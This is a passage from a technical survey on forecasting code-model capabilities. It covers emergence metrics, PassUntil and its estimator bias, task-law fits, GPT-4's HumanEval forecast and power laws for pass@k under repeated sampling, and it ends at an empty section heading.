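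It's unclear how much random seeds matter for large code models. The addition task required the models to go beyond their training data, where seeds tend to matter most, and the MMLU experiment rebuilt parts of a finished model instead of training new models. According to the survey, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But averaging over thousands of models trained differently would hide jumps that happen at different sizes, much as averaging over a benchmark hides jumps on single problems.

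### Choosing the smooth metric afterwards

Even if every past jump looks smooth under some metric, that helps predict the next jump only if researchers know which metric to use beforehand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that linear metrics may be a product of hindsight, since researchers looked for them only after seeing a jump in the measure they cared about. People use models to complete tasks, so the nonlinear score is often the one that matters, and it isn't clear that the linear score predicts it.

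Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. In this case we know to measure height. For many real tasks, especially ones that need a long chain of reasoning, we may not know how to split the work into steps that improve predictably until a model has already done the task. We might then be unable to predict which new tasks a model will solve, even with a perfect forecast of its loss.

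The complaint that smooth metrics are chosen after the fact is a strong objection to edit distance, which Schaeffer and colleagues applied to tasks already known for sudden gains. Cross-entropy loss is less vulnerable, because training minimises it and researchers had measured it all along. For code, p, the probability that a sampled program passes the tests, is easier still to defend, because the tests define success before anyone runs a model and sampling more programs doesn't change that definition. Forecasting remains a problem, because p can be too small to measure and smooth progress may not continue.

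The Google DeepMind report nevertheless argues that general abilities will probably grow fairly smoothly with compute and research effort, partly because extreme jumps are rare. In most reported cases of emergence the gain was 50 percentage points or less, and a literature search found only a few in which a model went from chance to over 90%. The two examples it gives are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect. In both cases, training compute had grown roughly tenfold or more, so models trained with intermediate amounts might have had intermediate scores. This suggests that complete surprises are rare, but a 40-point jump on a coding benchmark could still matter a great deal to users.

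### A search for emergence in software tasks

In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024), O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues looked for sudden gains in CodeGen, an open family of code models. They tested four sizes, from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, on fixing bugs in Java, translating Java into C#, and writing short descriptions of code changes. Each task had 100 cases. They scored the outputs by exact match with a reference answer and by textual similarity measures such as BLEU and CodeBLEU, and did not run the programs against tests.

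For each metric, the researchers fitted a straight line to the four scores against model size. They measured how far the scores lay from the line using the mean absolute error and the root mean square error, and treated a value above 0.10 as a sign of emergence. No task showed a sudden gain. The only values above the threshold came from a drop in performance on altered bug-fixing problems, where the largest model responded to one prompt with single-line comments instead of the expected code.

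The paper's worked example contains an error. It fits a line to the exact-match scores for one bug-fixing prompt, which were 0, 0, 0 and 0.01, and gives that line as −0.018 + 0.007x, where x is the number of parameters in billions. Ordinary least squares gives −0.0018 + 0.00068x, so both printed coefficients are about ten times too large. With the correct coefficients, the mean error is 0.0012 instead of the printed 0.032. The paper's results table has 0.0012, so the mistake seems to affect only the example.

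The threshold is a more serious problem. If the largest model had scored 80% and the others still zero, the mean error would be 80 times as large, or 0.096. That is below 0.10, so a jump from 0 to 80% would count as ordinary growth. The root mean square error would be above the threshold, at 0.118, but for a jump from 0 to 60% both errors would be below it, at 0.072 and 0.088. The errors stay small because the largest model, with 16.1 billion parameters, is far from the next largest, with 6.1 billion, so the line passes close to the last point however high it is.

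A finding of no emergence from this method is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. In this case, exact match stayed at or near zero at every model size, so there was no leap in that metric to miss. But a model that fails all 100 cases could still have an average success rate of up to 3%, and exact match also counts correct repairs as failures if they differ from the reference. The similarity scores can't fill this gap because, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, they are higher for answers that look like the reference, whether or not the code works. O'Brien and colleagues also note that most of the jumps reported by Wei and colleagues occurred in models with tens of billions of parameters or more, which are larger than the largest CodeGen model.

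## Measuring very low success rates and forecasting larger models

To predict when larger models will begin to solve a problem, we need to know how often small models solve it, even if that is once in 50,000 attempts. We can't extrapolate if every small model scores zero. Drawing the same number of programs for every problem is inefficient, because 200 programs are far too few when the success rate is 0.0001 and more than enough when it is 0.5. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, which adjusts the number of programs to the difficulty of the problem.

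### The PassUntil procedure

For each problem, the evaluator does the following:

1. Sample one program and run the tests on it.
2. Repeat until r programs have passed, or until the number of samples reaches a limit.
3. Record K, the number of programs sampled, and give the problem a score of r/K.

If r = 2 and the second pass comes on the 4,000th program, the score is 2/4,000, or 0.0005. Reaching r passes takes r/p samples on average, so with r = 2, a problem with p = 0.5 needs about four programs and one with p = 0.0001 needs about 20,000. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and limited sampling to 100,000 samples on most tasks and 10,000 on HumanEval.

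The "infinite resolution" in the paper's title requires an unlimited number of samples. With a limit of 10,000, PassUntil can miss a success rate of 0.0001, though its resolution is still much finer than that of most evaluations. In a pilot experiment on two BIG-Bench tasks, small open models that rarely succeeded with one sample answered most questions correctly at least once in 10,000 samples.

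Accidental passes matter more when the probabilities are this small. One of the two tasks, Emoji Movie, asks for the film that a string of emojis describes, and an answer counts as correct if the title appears anywhere in it. Titles that are common words, such as "it", can appear by luck, and large models passed those questions about as often as small ones. The researchers removed nine such questions out of 50. They also removed three of 50 questions from the other task, Date Understanding, because a model could copy the answer from the question. In code, the equivalent is a wrong program that passes weak tests.

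PassUntil is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time and hides any small improvement. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces another difficulty in forecasting these scores to the wrong options. On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options reduced that share to about 40%, because the probabilities of the wrong options also change as models grow.

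### The task law

To predict how p should grow with the number of parameters, N, Hu and colleagues derive essentially the same formula that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used for whole answers. They give each token i of a correct answer its own scaling law:

loss on token i = c_i · N^(−α_i) + L_i,

where L_i is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. If L_i is zero and α_i is the same for every token, multiplying the token probabilities gives

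p = exp(−c · N^(−α)), with c = Σ c_i.

Taking logarithms twice turns this into

log(−log p) = log c − α · log N,

which is a straight line when we plot log(−log p) against log N. Suppose that α = 0.5 and each model has four times as many parameters as the last, so that −log p halves each time. If the first model has p = 0.00001, the next three have p = 0.00316, 0.0562 and 0.237. With enough samples, the success rates of the first two would fix the line and predict the others.

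The derivation assumes that one correct answer is so much likelier than the others that we can ignore them. Programs rarely meet this condition, and arbitrary choices such as variable names keep L_i above zero. The law's fit to the data therefore justifies it better than the derivation does.

### Forecasts for a 2.4-billion-parameter model

To test the fit, Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, ranging from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. They trained the first series only on code and the second on a mixture of code and other text. They then fitted the law to the six smaller models in each series and predicted the score of the largest.

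They fitted the law in two ways. For the dataset-level fit, they averaged the scores over all problems and drew one line through the averages. For the instance-level fit, they drew a separate line for each problem, used it to predict the larger model's score on that problem, and averaged the predictions.

| Task and series | Actual score | Dataset-level forecast | Instance-level forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
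| HumanEval, code only | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | 0.05987 |
| HumanEval, mixed text | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | 0.04402 |
| Date Understanding, mixed text | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | 0.00352 |
| Emoji Movie, mixed text | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | 0.003112 |

On HumanEval, the instance-level forecasts were off by 0.05% and 2.9% of the actual score, and the dataset-level forecasts were off by 9% and 21%. On Emoji Movie, the dataset-level forecast was more accurate, with an error of 9% compared with 19% for the instance-level forecast.

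A dataset-level fit can give a wrong forecast even if every problem follows the law exactly. In a hypothetical case with four models and two problems, −log p halves from each model to the next, starting at 2 on the easy problem and 32 on the hard one. The average p is then 6.8%, 18.4%, 30.3% and 39.9%. Fitting the law to the first three averages predicts 46% for the fourth model, because gains on the easy problem shrink as p approaches 1 and the hard one has barely begun to contribute. Three of the four dataset-level forecasts in the table were also too high.

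The researchers based the instance-level forecasts on both pass counts and the loss on the reference answers, because small models passed the hardest problems too few times to fit a line. They measured how loss related to the success rate on easier problems, predicted each hard problem's loss for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, and converted that loss into a success rate. They argue that they used the loss only to save computing and wouldn't have needed it with enough samples.

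Success rates on individual problems can be much less regular than the average. On one easy HumanEval problem, the success rate went from 0.4% in the smallest model to 5%, 35%, 36%, 57% and 80% in the next five. The plateau around 35% doesn't fit a straight line, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some problems deviate from the law.

The error of 0.05% is probably partly luck. If each problem had 1,600 sampled programs, as some of the published success rates suggest, sampling error alone could be as much as 0.8% of the HumanEval score. The forecast also covered only a short distance, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much training compute. The result is good evidence that small success rates help predict how larger models perform, but weak evidence about forecasts over several orders of magnitude.

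### The bias of the PassUntil score

Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate of p, the value of p that makes the observed result most probable. However, a short calculation shows that this estimate is too high on average.

Take r = 1. The first pass comes on sample k with probability p(1 − p)^(k − 1), and the score is then 1/k. Adding up over all k gives a mean score of

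Σ p(1 − p)^(k − 1) / k = p · ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

At p = 0.00001, the mean score is about 11.5 times p. A limit of 100,000 samples lowers it only to about 11.3 times p, if problems with no passing sample are scored as zero. With r = 2, the mean score is close to 2p when p is small.

The excess comes from rare early passes. With p = 0.00001 and r = 1, the median score is 0.000014, which is fairly close to p. But in about one run in 1,000, the first pass comes within 100 samples, and the score is then at least 0.01, or 1,000 times p. Very late passes can't offset these high scores, because the score can't fall below zero.

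For r of 2 or more, (r − 1)/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate. The last sample is always a pass, because sampling stops on a pass, so the formula excludes it and takes the pass rate among the others. This doesn't work when r = 1, where the only unbiased estimate is 1 if the first program passes and 0 otherwise, which ignores all later samples.

The unbiased estimate is still imprecise when r is small. With r = 2 and p = 0.00001, its standard deviation is over three times p. With r = 10, the standard deviation falls to about 35% of p, but reaching ten passes would take a million samples on average.

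The bias also changes the slope of the fitted line. The next table shows the mean scores of the four models from the task law example under PassUntil, with no limit on samples.

| True p | Mean score, r = 1 | Mean score, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.000115 | 0.00002 |
| 0.00316 | 0.0183 | 0.00623 |
| 0.0562 | 0.171 | 0.0987 |
| 0.237 | 0.447 | 0.344 |

A benchmark with many problems of equal difficulty would give averages close to these means. With r = 1, the first three points still lie almost exactly on a straight line, but its slope is about 18% too steep. Extending the line gives a forecast of 46% for the fourth model. An evaluator who then measured that model with PassUntil would get about 45% and conclude that the forecast was accurate, although the true success probability is 24%. If a forecast and a measurement both use the same biased score, their agreement isn't enough to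 show that either is right.

With r = 2, the slope is 9% too steep between the first two models and 13% too steep between the next two. The line now bends slightly, as if progress were speeding up.

The distortion is smaller on a benchmark of mixed difficulty, because the easier problems contribute most of the average and their scores are proportionally less biased. It may not have affected the published HumanEval forecasts at all. Hu and colleagues list success rates for two of the problems, and one of the rates is 0.796875. With r equal to 1 or 2, r/K can't produce that rate, because it can't take any value between 2/3 and 1. All the listed rates are multiples of 1/1,600, so they look like ordinary pass rates from a fixed number of samples, which don't have this bias.

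### Progress that speeds up

Performance on some tasks improved smoothly but faster than the task law predicts. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model has to infer an unusual rule from four examples in the prompt. One task is to rewrite the date 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. Each task had 20 questions, and they drew at most 100,000 samples per question.

On five of the eight tasks, the plot of log(−log p) against log N curved downwards instead of following a straight line, so the exponent α seemed to grow with model size. The researchers call this "accelerated emergence". On the other three tasks, the smallest one or two models never succeeded, which left too few points to judge. The five may not all be examples of faster improvement, because the paper seems to include among them a task where a minus sign means addition, and performance on that task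 fell as models grew.

A common explanation for sudden gains is that a task requires several steps, all of which must be right. Hu and colleagues prove that this can't produce acceleration if each step follows the task law. The success rates of the steps multiply, so their values of −log p add up:

−log p = Σ c_i · N^(−α_i).

The steepness of the curve on the plot is an average of the exponents α_i, weighted by each step's contribution to this sum. Steps with a large α_i improve quickly and soon contribute little, so the weight shifts towards steps with a smaller α_i. The curve therefore flattens, or stays straight if all the exponents are equal.

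Suppose each of two steps starts with −log p = 8, and each doubling of model size halves this value for the first step and divides it by 1.41 for the second. The first doubling divides the total by 1.66 and the fourth divides it by 1.53. With further doublings, the factor approaches 1.41.

The theorem rules out chained steps as a cause of growth faster than the law, provided that each step obeys the law. If one step improves faster than the law predicts, the whole chain can too. The theorem is consistent with the argument that multiplying success rates can make a score jump, because the law itself produces a steep rise in p.

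The second theorem concerns a model with several ways to solve the same task. Hu and colleagues call these "circuits", a term for parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. They describe the combination as majority voting, but their formula uses only the circuit with the highest success rate. If each circuit follows the law, then

log(−log p) = the smallest of (log c_i − α_i · log N).

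Each term is a straight line, and the lowest line at each point forms a curve that gets steeper wherever a different line becomes the lowest.

For example, a model might have a crude method whose −log p starts at 8 and falls by a factor of 1.19 with each doubling of size, and a general method whose −log p starts at 32 and halves. The crude method is better for the first two doublings, during which p rises only from 0.03% to 0.35%. The general method is better from the third doubling on, and after five doublings p is 37%. A forecaster who saw only the first three models would have predicted 3.5% for that size. More samples wouldn't have helped much, because the general method succeeded only about once in 100 trillion attempts in the smallest model.

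Hu and colleagues fitted a softened version of this formula, with two circuits, to their results, and it matched them better than the task law did. This only weakly supports the explanation, because the formula has four adjustable parameters instead of two and they had at most seven models to fit. They also fitted these curves after the fact, and they call their own test of the hypothesis superficial.

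Averaging over questions could explain the bend more simply. If the two curves in the example belonged to two questions instead of two methods, the average p would bend in much the same way, because the question with the higher success rate dominates the average. The researchers used only dataset-level fits here because they thought questions testing the same skill might not vary much in difficulty. Fitting a separate curve for each question would show whether that is true.

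### GPT-4's HumanEval forecast

The earlier precedent for this work was OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes a forecast over a much longer distance. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most one thousandth of its compute, and recorded the predictions before training finished. The formula was

−(mean of log p) = a · C^(−b),

where C is training compute and a and b are positive constants.

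The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of samples. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

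Compared with the PassUntil forecasts, this is stronger evidence that success rates in code can be predictable over a long range. However, a sudden gain was most likely on the hardest problems, and the result doesn't rule out surprises there. The report also gives no sample counts, model sizes or numerical errors for the forecast, so outsiders can't repeat it. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict, citing Hindsight Neglect, a task on which earlier models had got worse with size but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

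Keeping only problems with at least one pass may also distort the fit. If a model's true pass rate is 1/n on many problems and it gets n attempts at each, it will solve about 63% of them at least once. Its average measured pass rate on those will be about 1.58/n, because the problems it never solved are excluded. Small models will therefore look better than they are, which makes progress look slower.

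### Mean of the logs, log of the mean

OpenAI's formula predicts the mean of log p, which isn't the same as the logarithm of the mean p. For example, if a model solves two problems with probabilities 0.5 and 0.0001, the mean of p is 0.25, and its natural logarithm is −1.39. The mean of the two logarithms is −4.95, which corresponds to a success probability of 0.0071. The same model can therefore appear to solve a quarter of its problems or fewer than one in a hundred, depending on which average is used.

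They also respond differently to progress. If p on the hard problem rises tenfold to 0.001, the mean p barely changes, from 0.25005 to 0.2505, while the value corresponding to the mean of log p more than triples, from 0.0071 to 0.0224. The mean of log p is therefore better for detecting early progress on hard problems, but it gives little information about the score a benchmark would report.

By Jensen's inequality, the mean of log p is never higher than the log of the mean, so exponentiating a forecast of the mean of log p gives a lower bound on the average pass rate. The bound is close to the true value only when the problems have similar success probabilities, so sorting them by difficulty, as OpenAI did, makes the forecast easier to interpret. For two problems with p = 0.4 and 0.5, the bound is 0.447 and the average pass rate is 0.45. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the same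 inequality to pass@k in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, where the mean of −log(pass@k) is an upper bound on −log of the mean pass@k.

Sampling until the first pass turns out to be well suited to estimating log p, although not by taking the logarithm of 1/K. van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, study this problem for computer models of human behaviour. If the first success comes on sample K, an unbiased estimate of the natural logarithm of p is

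−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)),

or zero if K = 1. For K = 4 this gives −1.83, whereas the logarithm of 1/4 is −1.39. When p is small, the simpler estimate is too high by about 0.58 on average, which is like overstating p by a factor of 1.8.

No method with a fixed number of samples can estimate log p without bias, and van Opheusden and colleagues warn that the resulting errors can distort fitted parameters or reverse a comparison between models. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) extends the formula to r successes by starting the sum at 1/r instead of 1. For small p, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from about 1.28 with one success to 0.80 with two and 0.32 with ten.

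An evaluator could average these estimates over problems to get the quantity in OpenAI's formula. That would avoid discarding problems that had no pass in a fixed batch, but it would require sampling each problem until a sample passed. Capping the number of samples would bring back some of the bias.

### How far ahead the forecasts work

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* tested how the accuracy of a forecast depends on how far it extrapolates in compute. The study's Pythia models, including checkpoints saved partway through training, covered about five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers held out the model trained with the most compute, fitted their formula to models trained with less, and compared the forecast with the real result. They repeated this with different limits on the compute of the models in the fit.

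On school mathematics problems, forecasts of pass@1 and pass@100 were reliable only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target model's compute. For pass@10,000, the limit was about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Beyond these limits, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable. OpenAI's forecast covered three orders of magnitude, but the two results aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used coding problems and excluded the hardest ones.

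Even the reliable forecasts were fairly rough. For pass@1 and pass@100, the error levelled off at about 10% of −log(pass@k). If the true pass@1 were 3%, an error of that size would give a forecast of 2.1% or 4.3%. The relative error was larger for pass@10,000, but this matters less when nearly every problem is solved at least once. If the true score were 99%, a forecast with twice the correct −log(pass@k) would still be 98%.

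The study compared compute with two other predictors, the combination of parameters and training tokens, and the probability that a model gives to the reference solutions. All three were about equally accurate, but the fitted constants settled much sooner when the predictor was the probability of the reference solutions. On the school problems, these constants were stable even when the largest model in the fit had about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On harder competition problems, they were stable only up to a gap of about 100 times. The researchers don't know why the probability of one particular solution tracks the success rate so well when many solutions are valid. Their result supports Hu and colleagues' use of loss for hard problems, at least in mathematics.

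A forecast based on compute also assumes that developers divide that compute sensibly between a larger model and more training data. Two models trained with the same compute can perform very differently if one is far too large for its data. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* proves that its formula for parameters and tokens reduces to its compute formula when the division is optimal, and calculates the penalty for departing from that division.

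The best way to divide training compute between model size and training text can change when the model will get many attempts. Roberts and colleagues fitted scaling laws for pass@k to 106 small models. They compared models using the same compute to generate answers, so a model half the size could make twice as many attempts. They forecast that smaller models trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter would do better. They then trained such models and confirmed the advantage on eight simple tasks, none of which involved code.

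### Newer results for code

A larger test that did include code came from researchers at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted

−log(pass@1) = A / C^α

to the cheaper models, with separate constants for each benchmark, and predicted the results of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error on HumanEval was 1.7 percentage points, or 5.1% of the score. On LBPP, another set of programming problems, it was 1.5 points, or 13.4%. A more flexible curve that allows one change of slope did worse on HumanEval (8.3%) but better on LBPP (6.7%), so the simple law isn't always the best choice.

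Krajewski and colleagues also forecast pass@k on HumanEval with a formula that uses both compute and k. They fitted it to results from models below a compute threshold with k up to 32, and its average error on the remaining results was 2.8 points, or 7.9%. In their data, extra attempts reduced −log(pass@k) faster for models trained with more compute.

Krajewski and colleagues disagree with predicting loss first and then converting it into a score. In their comparison, this two-stage method had about three times the relative error of the direct forecast, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the second stage. But direct forecasts need usable scores, and they left out models that scored less than five points above chance because those results were too noisy. Their success therefore doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the rise from models that almost always failed,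 the case PassUntil is meant for. Their forecasts were also unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which differed by task.

Changing the training data can also invalidate a forecast. When Krajewski and colleagues trained similar models on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance level, while several other benchmarks still improved predictably. The law relating compute to HumanEval scores applies only to one data mixture and training method.

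Loss on code is easier to predict than pass rates. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) measured loss for 117 models and tested its forecasts on three that took more compute to train. The better of its two formulas predicted their loss with errors of about 0.1% to 1%. But as the problem with reference solutions shows, a small error in predicted loss doesn't guarantee a small error in the predicted number of working programs.

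Most of these forecasts concern models straight after pretraining, but developers usually train a model further before releasing it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that lower pretraining loss strongly predicted higher pass@1 after reinforcement learning, and that the relationship became more consistent with more reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss was less closely related to models' scores after training on worked examples but just before reinforcement learning. A weak score at that stage may therefore poorly predict what the finished model can do.

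## How success grows with more attempts

Researchers can also keep one model fixed and measure how its score rises with more attempts at each problem. The share of problems solved at least once in k attempts (coverage, or pass@k) often rises along a simple curve as k grows by several orders of magnitude. At large k, the curve's shape depends almost entirely on the hardest problems in the benchmark.

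### Thousands of attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at problems in competitive programming, mathematics and formal proof. They also tested software repair on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues, but stopped at 250 attempts per issue because each attempt is a whole session in which the model searches and edits a code repository.

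| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts | If p were the same on every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests programming problems | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH competition problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) | 100% |
| Pythia, all eight sizes, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) | 0% |

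The last column assumes that p equals the one-attempt score on every problem. As with Codex, measured coverage was much lower.

With 250 attempts at each issue, a weaker open model overtook the best system on SWE-bench Lite at the time, which solved 43% of the issues with one attempt. Using the same software, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models and prices are from 2024.

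Mathematics problems usually come without tests to pick out the correct attempt, so higher coverage helps much less. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000, while the best method of choosing a final answer improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain that majority voting stalls because the vote settles on the model's most common answer as samples increase. If that answer is wrong, further samples make the wrong choice more certain. In 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, a one-billion-parameter Llama model produced a correct answer at least once for 88% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only 45%.

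### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

Brown and colleagues borrowed the formula that OpenAI had used to forecast GPT-4's coding score and replaced training compute with the number of attempts:

−log(pass@k) = a · k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and benchmark. This is a power law in k. The fit is good in most cases but not all, and it was noticeably poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs. For Pythia-160M on MATH, the constants that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, fitted to the same data give 0.14% for one attempt and 61% for 10,000. The measured values were 0.27% and 57%.

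Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that this law seems to contradict simple probability. On a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. With p = 0.01, every 100 more attempts multiply the chance of failure by 0.37. Under a power law with b = 0.37, making ten times as many attempts divides −log(pass@k) by only 2.3. When they plotted the Pythia results for each problem separately, each curve fell exponentially, but the average over the problems followed a power law.

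This happens because p varies between problems. The table shows the chance that every attempt fails for each of three problems, and the average of those chances.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 42.4% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 36.8% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 0.002% |

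Between 10 and 1,000 attempts, the average falls slowly because each time the model has nearly solved one problem, a harder one remains. After that, the average falls quickly because no harder problem is left. A real benchmark also has a hardest problem, so if every p is above zero, its average must eventually stop following a power law and fall exponentially too.

For an exact power law we need a continuous spread of difficulty that reaches down to zero. Suppose p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average chance of k straight failures is then

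∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1), with p running from 0 to 1,

so pass@k = k/(k + 1). The model solves 50% of the problems with one attempt, 90% with nine and 99% with 99. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and these make up about 1/k of the total.

This result depends on the problems with p near zero. If p is instead spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, the average failure rate after 99 attempts is about 0.00003%, compared with 1% in the example above, and it falls exponentially with further attempts.

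### What the exponent means

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. Let f(p) be the density of p, so that the area under f between two values is the share of problems in that range. If f(p) is close to C · p^(b − 1) near zero, for positive constants C and b, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law with exponent b requires a density of this form near zero.

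Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) give a short derivation in *More Bang for the Buck*. When k is large, only problems with a small p are still unsolved, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to exp(−kp). The average failure rate is therefore about ∫ C · p^(b − 1) · exp(−kp) dp. Substituting z = kp turns this into C · Γ(b) · k^(−b). When pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved. The uniform case has C = 1 and b = 1, which gives the expected 1/k.

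The exponent b therefore measures how quickly the number of problems falls as difficulty increases. Each tenfold range of p contains 10^(−b) times as many problems as the range above it. Bay and Yearick note that halving the share of unsolved problems takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts.

| Case | b | Problems in each tenfold step, relative to the one above | Increase in attempts to halve the unsolved share |
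|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform p | 1 | 10% | 2-fold |
| Pythia-12B, MATH | 0.370 | 43% | 6.5-fold |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 0.34 | 46% | 7.7-fold |
| Pythia-70M, MATH | 0.194 | 64% | 36-fold |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes what happens when nearly all the problems are solved, and according to the fitted law, Pythia-70M would still have solved only about 26% of them after 10,000 attempts. *DecompRL* (2026), which trains models to write code in modules, offers an interpretation that doesn't depend on large k. It treats a problem as solved once k reaches 1/p, so coverage is the share of problems for which log(1/p) is at most log k. The power law then implies that log(1/p) has a Gumbel distribution, which arises when we take the largest of many random quantities. This would fit problems with several separate requirements, where the hardest one determines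 p, but the same curve could have other causes.

Brown and colleagues also observed that the coverage curves of models from one family look like the same S-curve shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis of attempts. An exact shift would give every model in the family the same b, but the fitted values for Pythia on MATH rise steadily with model size, from 0.194 to 0.370. The larger models therefore solved the same problems with fewer attempts and also had proportionally fewer problems in the far tail, where a single attempt rarely succeeds.

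A benchmark is not guaranteed to have a suitable spread of difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to pursue results that show a neat law. The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark, and removing a few very hard problems could change it.

### Forecasting beyond the samples drawn

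Fifty samples per problem are too few to compute the unbiased estimator of pass@1,000, so an evaluator who wants to forecast it from them has to assume something about the shape of the curve or the distribution of p.

The simplest approach is to plot measured pass@k values on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues explain why this works badly when samples are few. All the points come from the same samples, so they aren't independent. If a problem has some passes and some failures, its estimate of pass@10 determines its estimate of pass@20. The points also differ in precision. With 100 samples and p = 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimate is 30% of the true value for pass@1 and only 0.5% for pass@100, yet ordinary regression gives the two points equal weight.

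A more basic problem is that the early part of the curve may have the wrong slope for predicting the rest. Suppose the share of problems unsolved after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.05/k^0.2. On log-log axes, a straight line through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.025% of problems will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 0.8%, about 32 times as high, because the first term dominates at the start but the second falls much more slowly. Measuring the early points more precisely wouldn't fix this, since the line already uses their exact values.

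Kazdan and colleagues' criticisms are sound, but they tested a slightly different formula from the one Brown and colleagues fitted. Their version makes pass@k proportional to a power of k, which has no upper limit, and its forecasts often exceeded 100%. Brown and colleagues' formula, −log(pass@k) = a · k^(−b), can't exceed 100%, so it might have forecast more accurately.

The alternative is to estimate the distribution of p and calculate pass@k from that. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) describes both papers' forecasts of repeated sampling this way. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted problems into bins by observed pass rate, putting those with no passes in the lowest bin, and chose the distribution that best matched the bin counts. In simulations with a known true exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line. Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning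 put too much weight on very hard problems, which made forecasts for large k too low.

Their own method uses the counts directly. It assumes that p follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, whose density is proportional to p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1). Near zero this has the form that the theorem requires, with b = α. If problem i has c_i passes in n_i samples, the probability of that result is

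C(n_i, c_i) · B(c_i + α, n_i − c_i + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. This is called the beta-binomial distribution. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all problems and finds the α and β that make the product largest. A problem with no passes needs no special treatment, because the formula already accounts for both a very small p and bad luck. The forecast is then

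pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

For example, α = 0.5 and β = 4.5 give an average p of 0.1. The forecast is 80% for pass@100 and 98% for pass@10,000.

### Sampling the hardest problems

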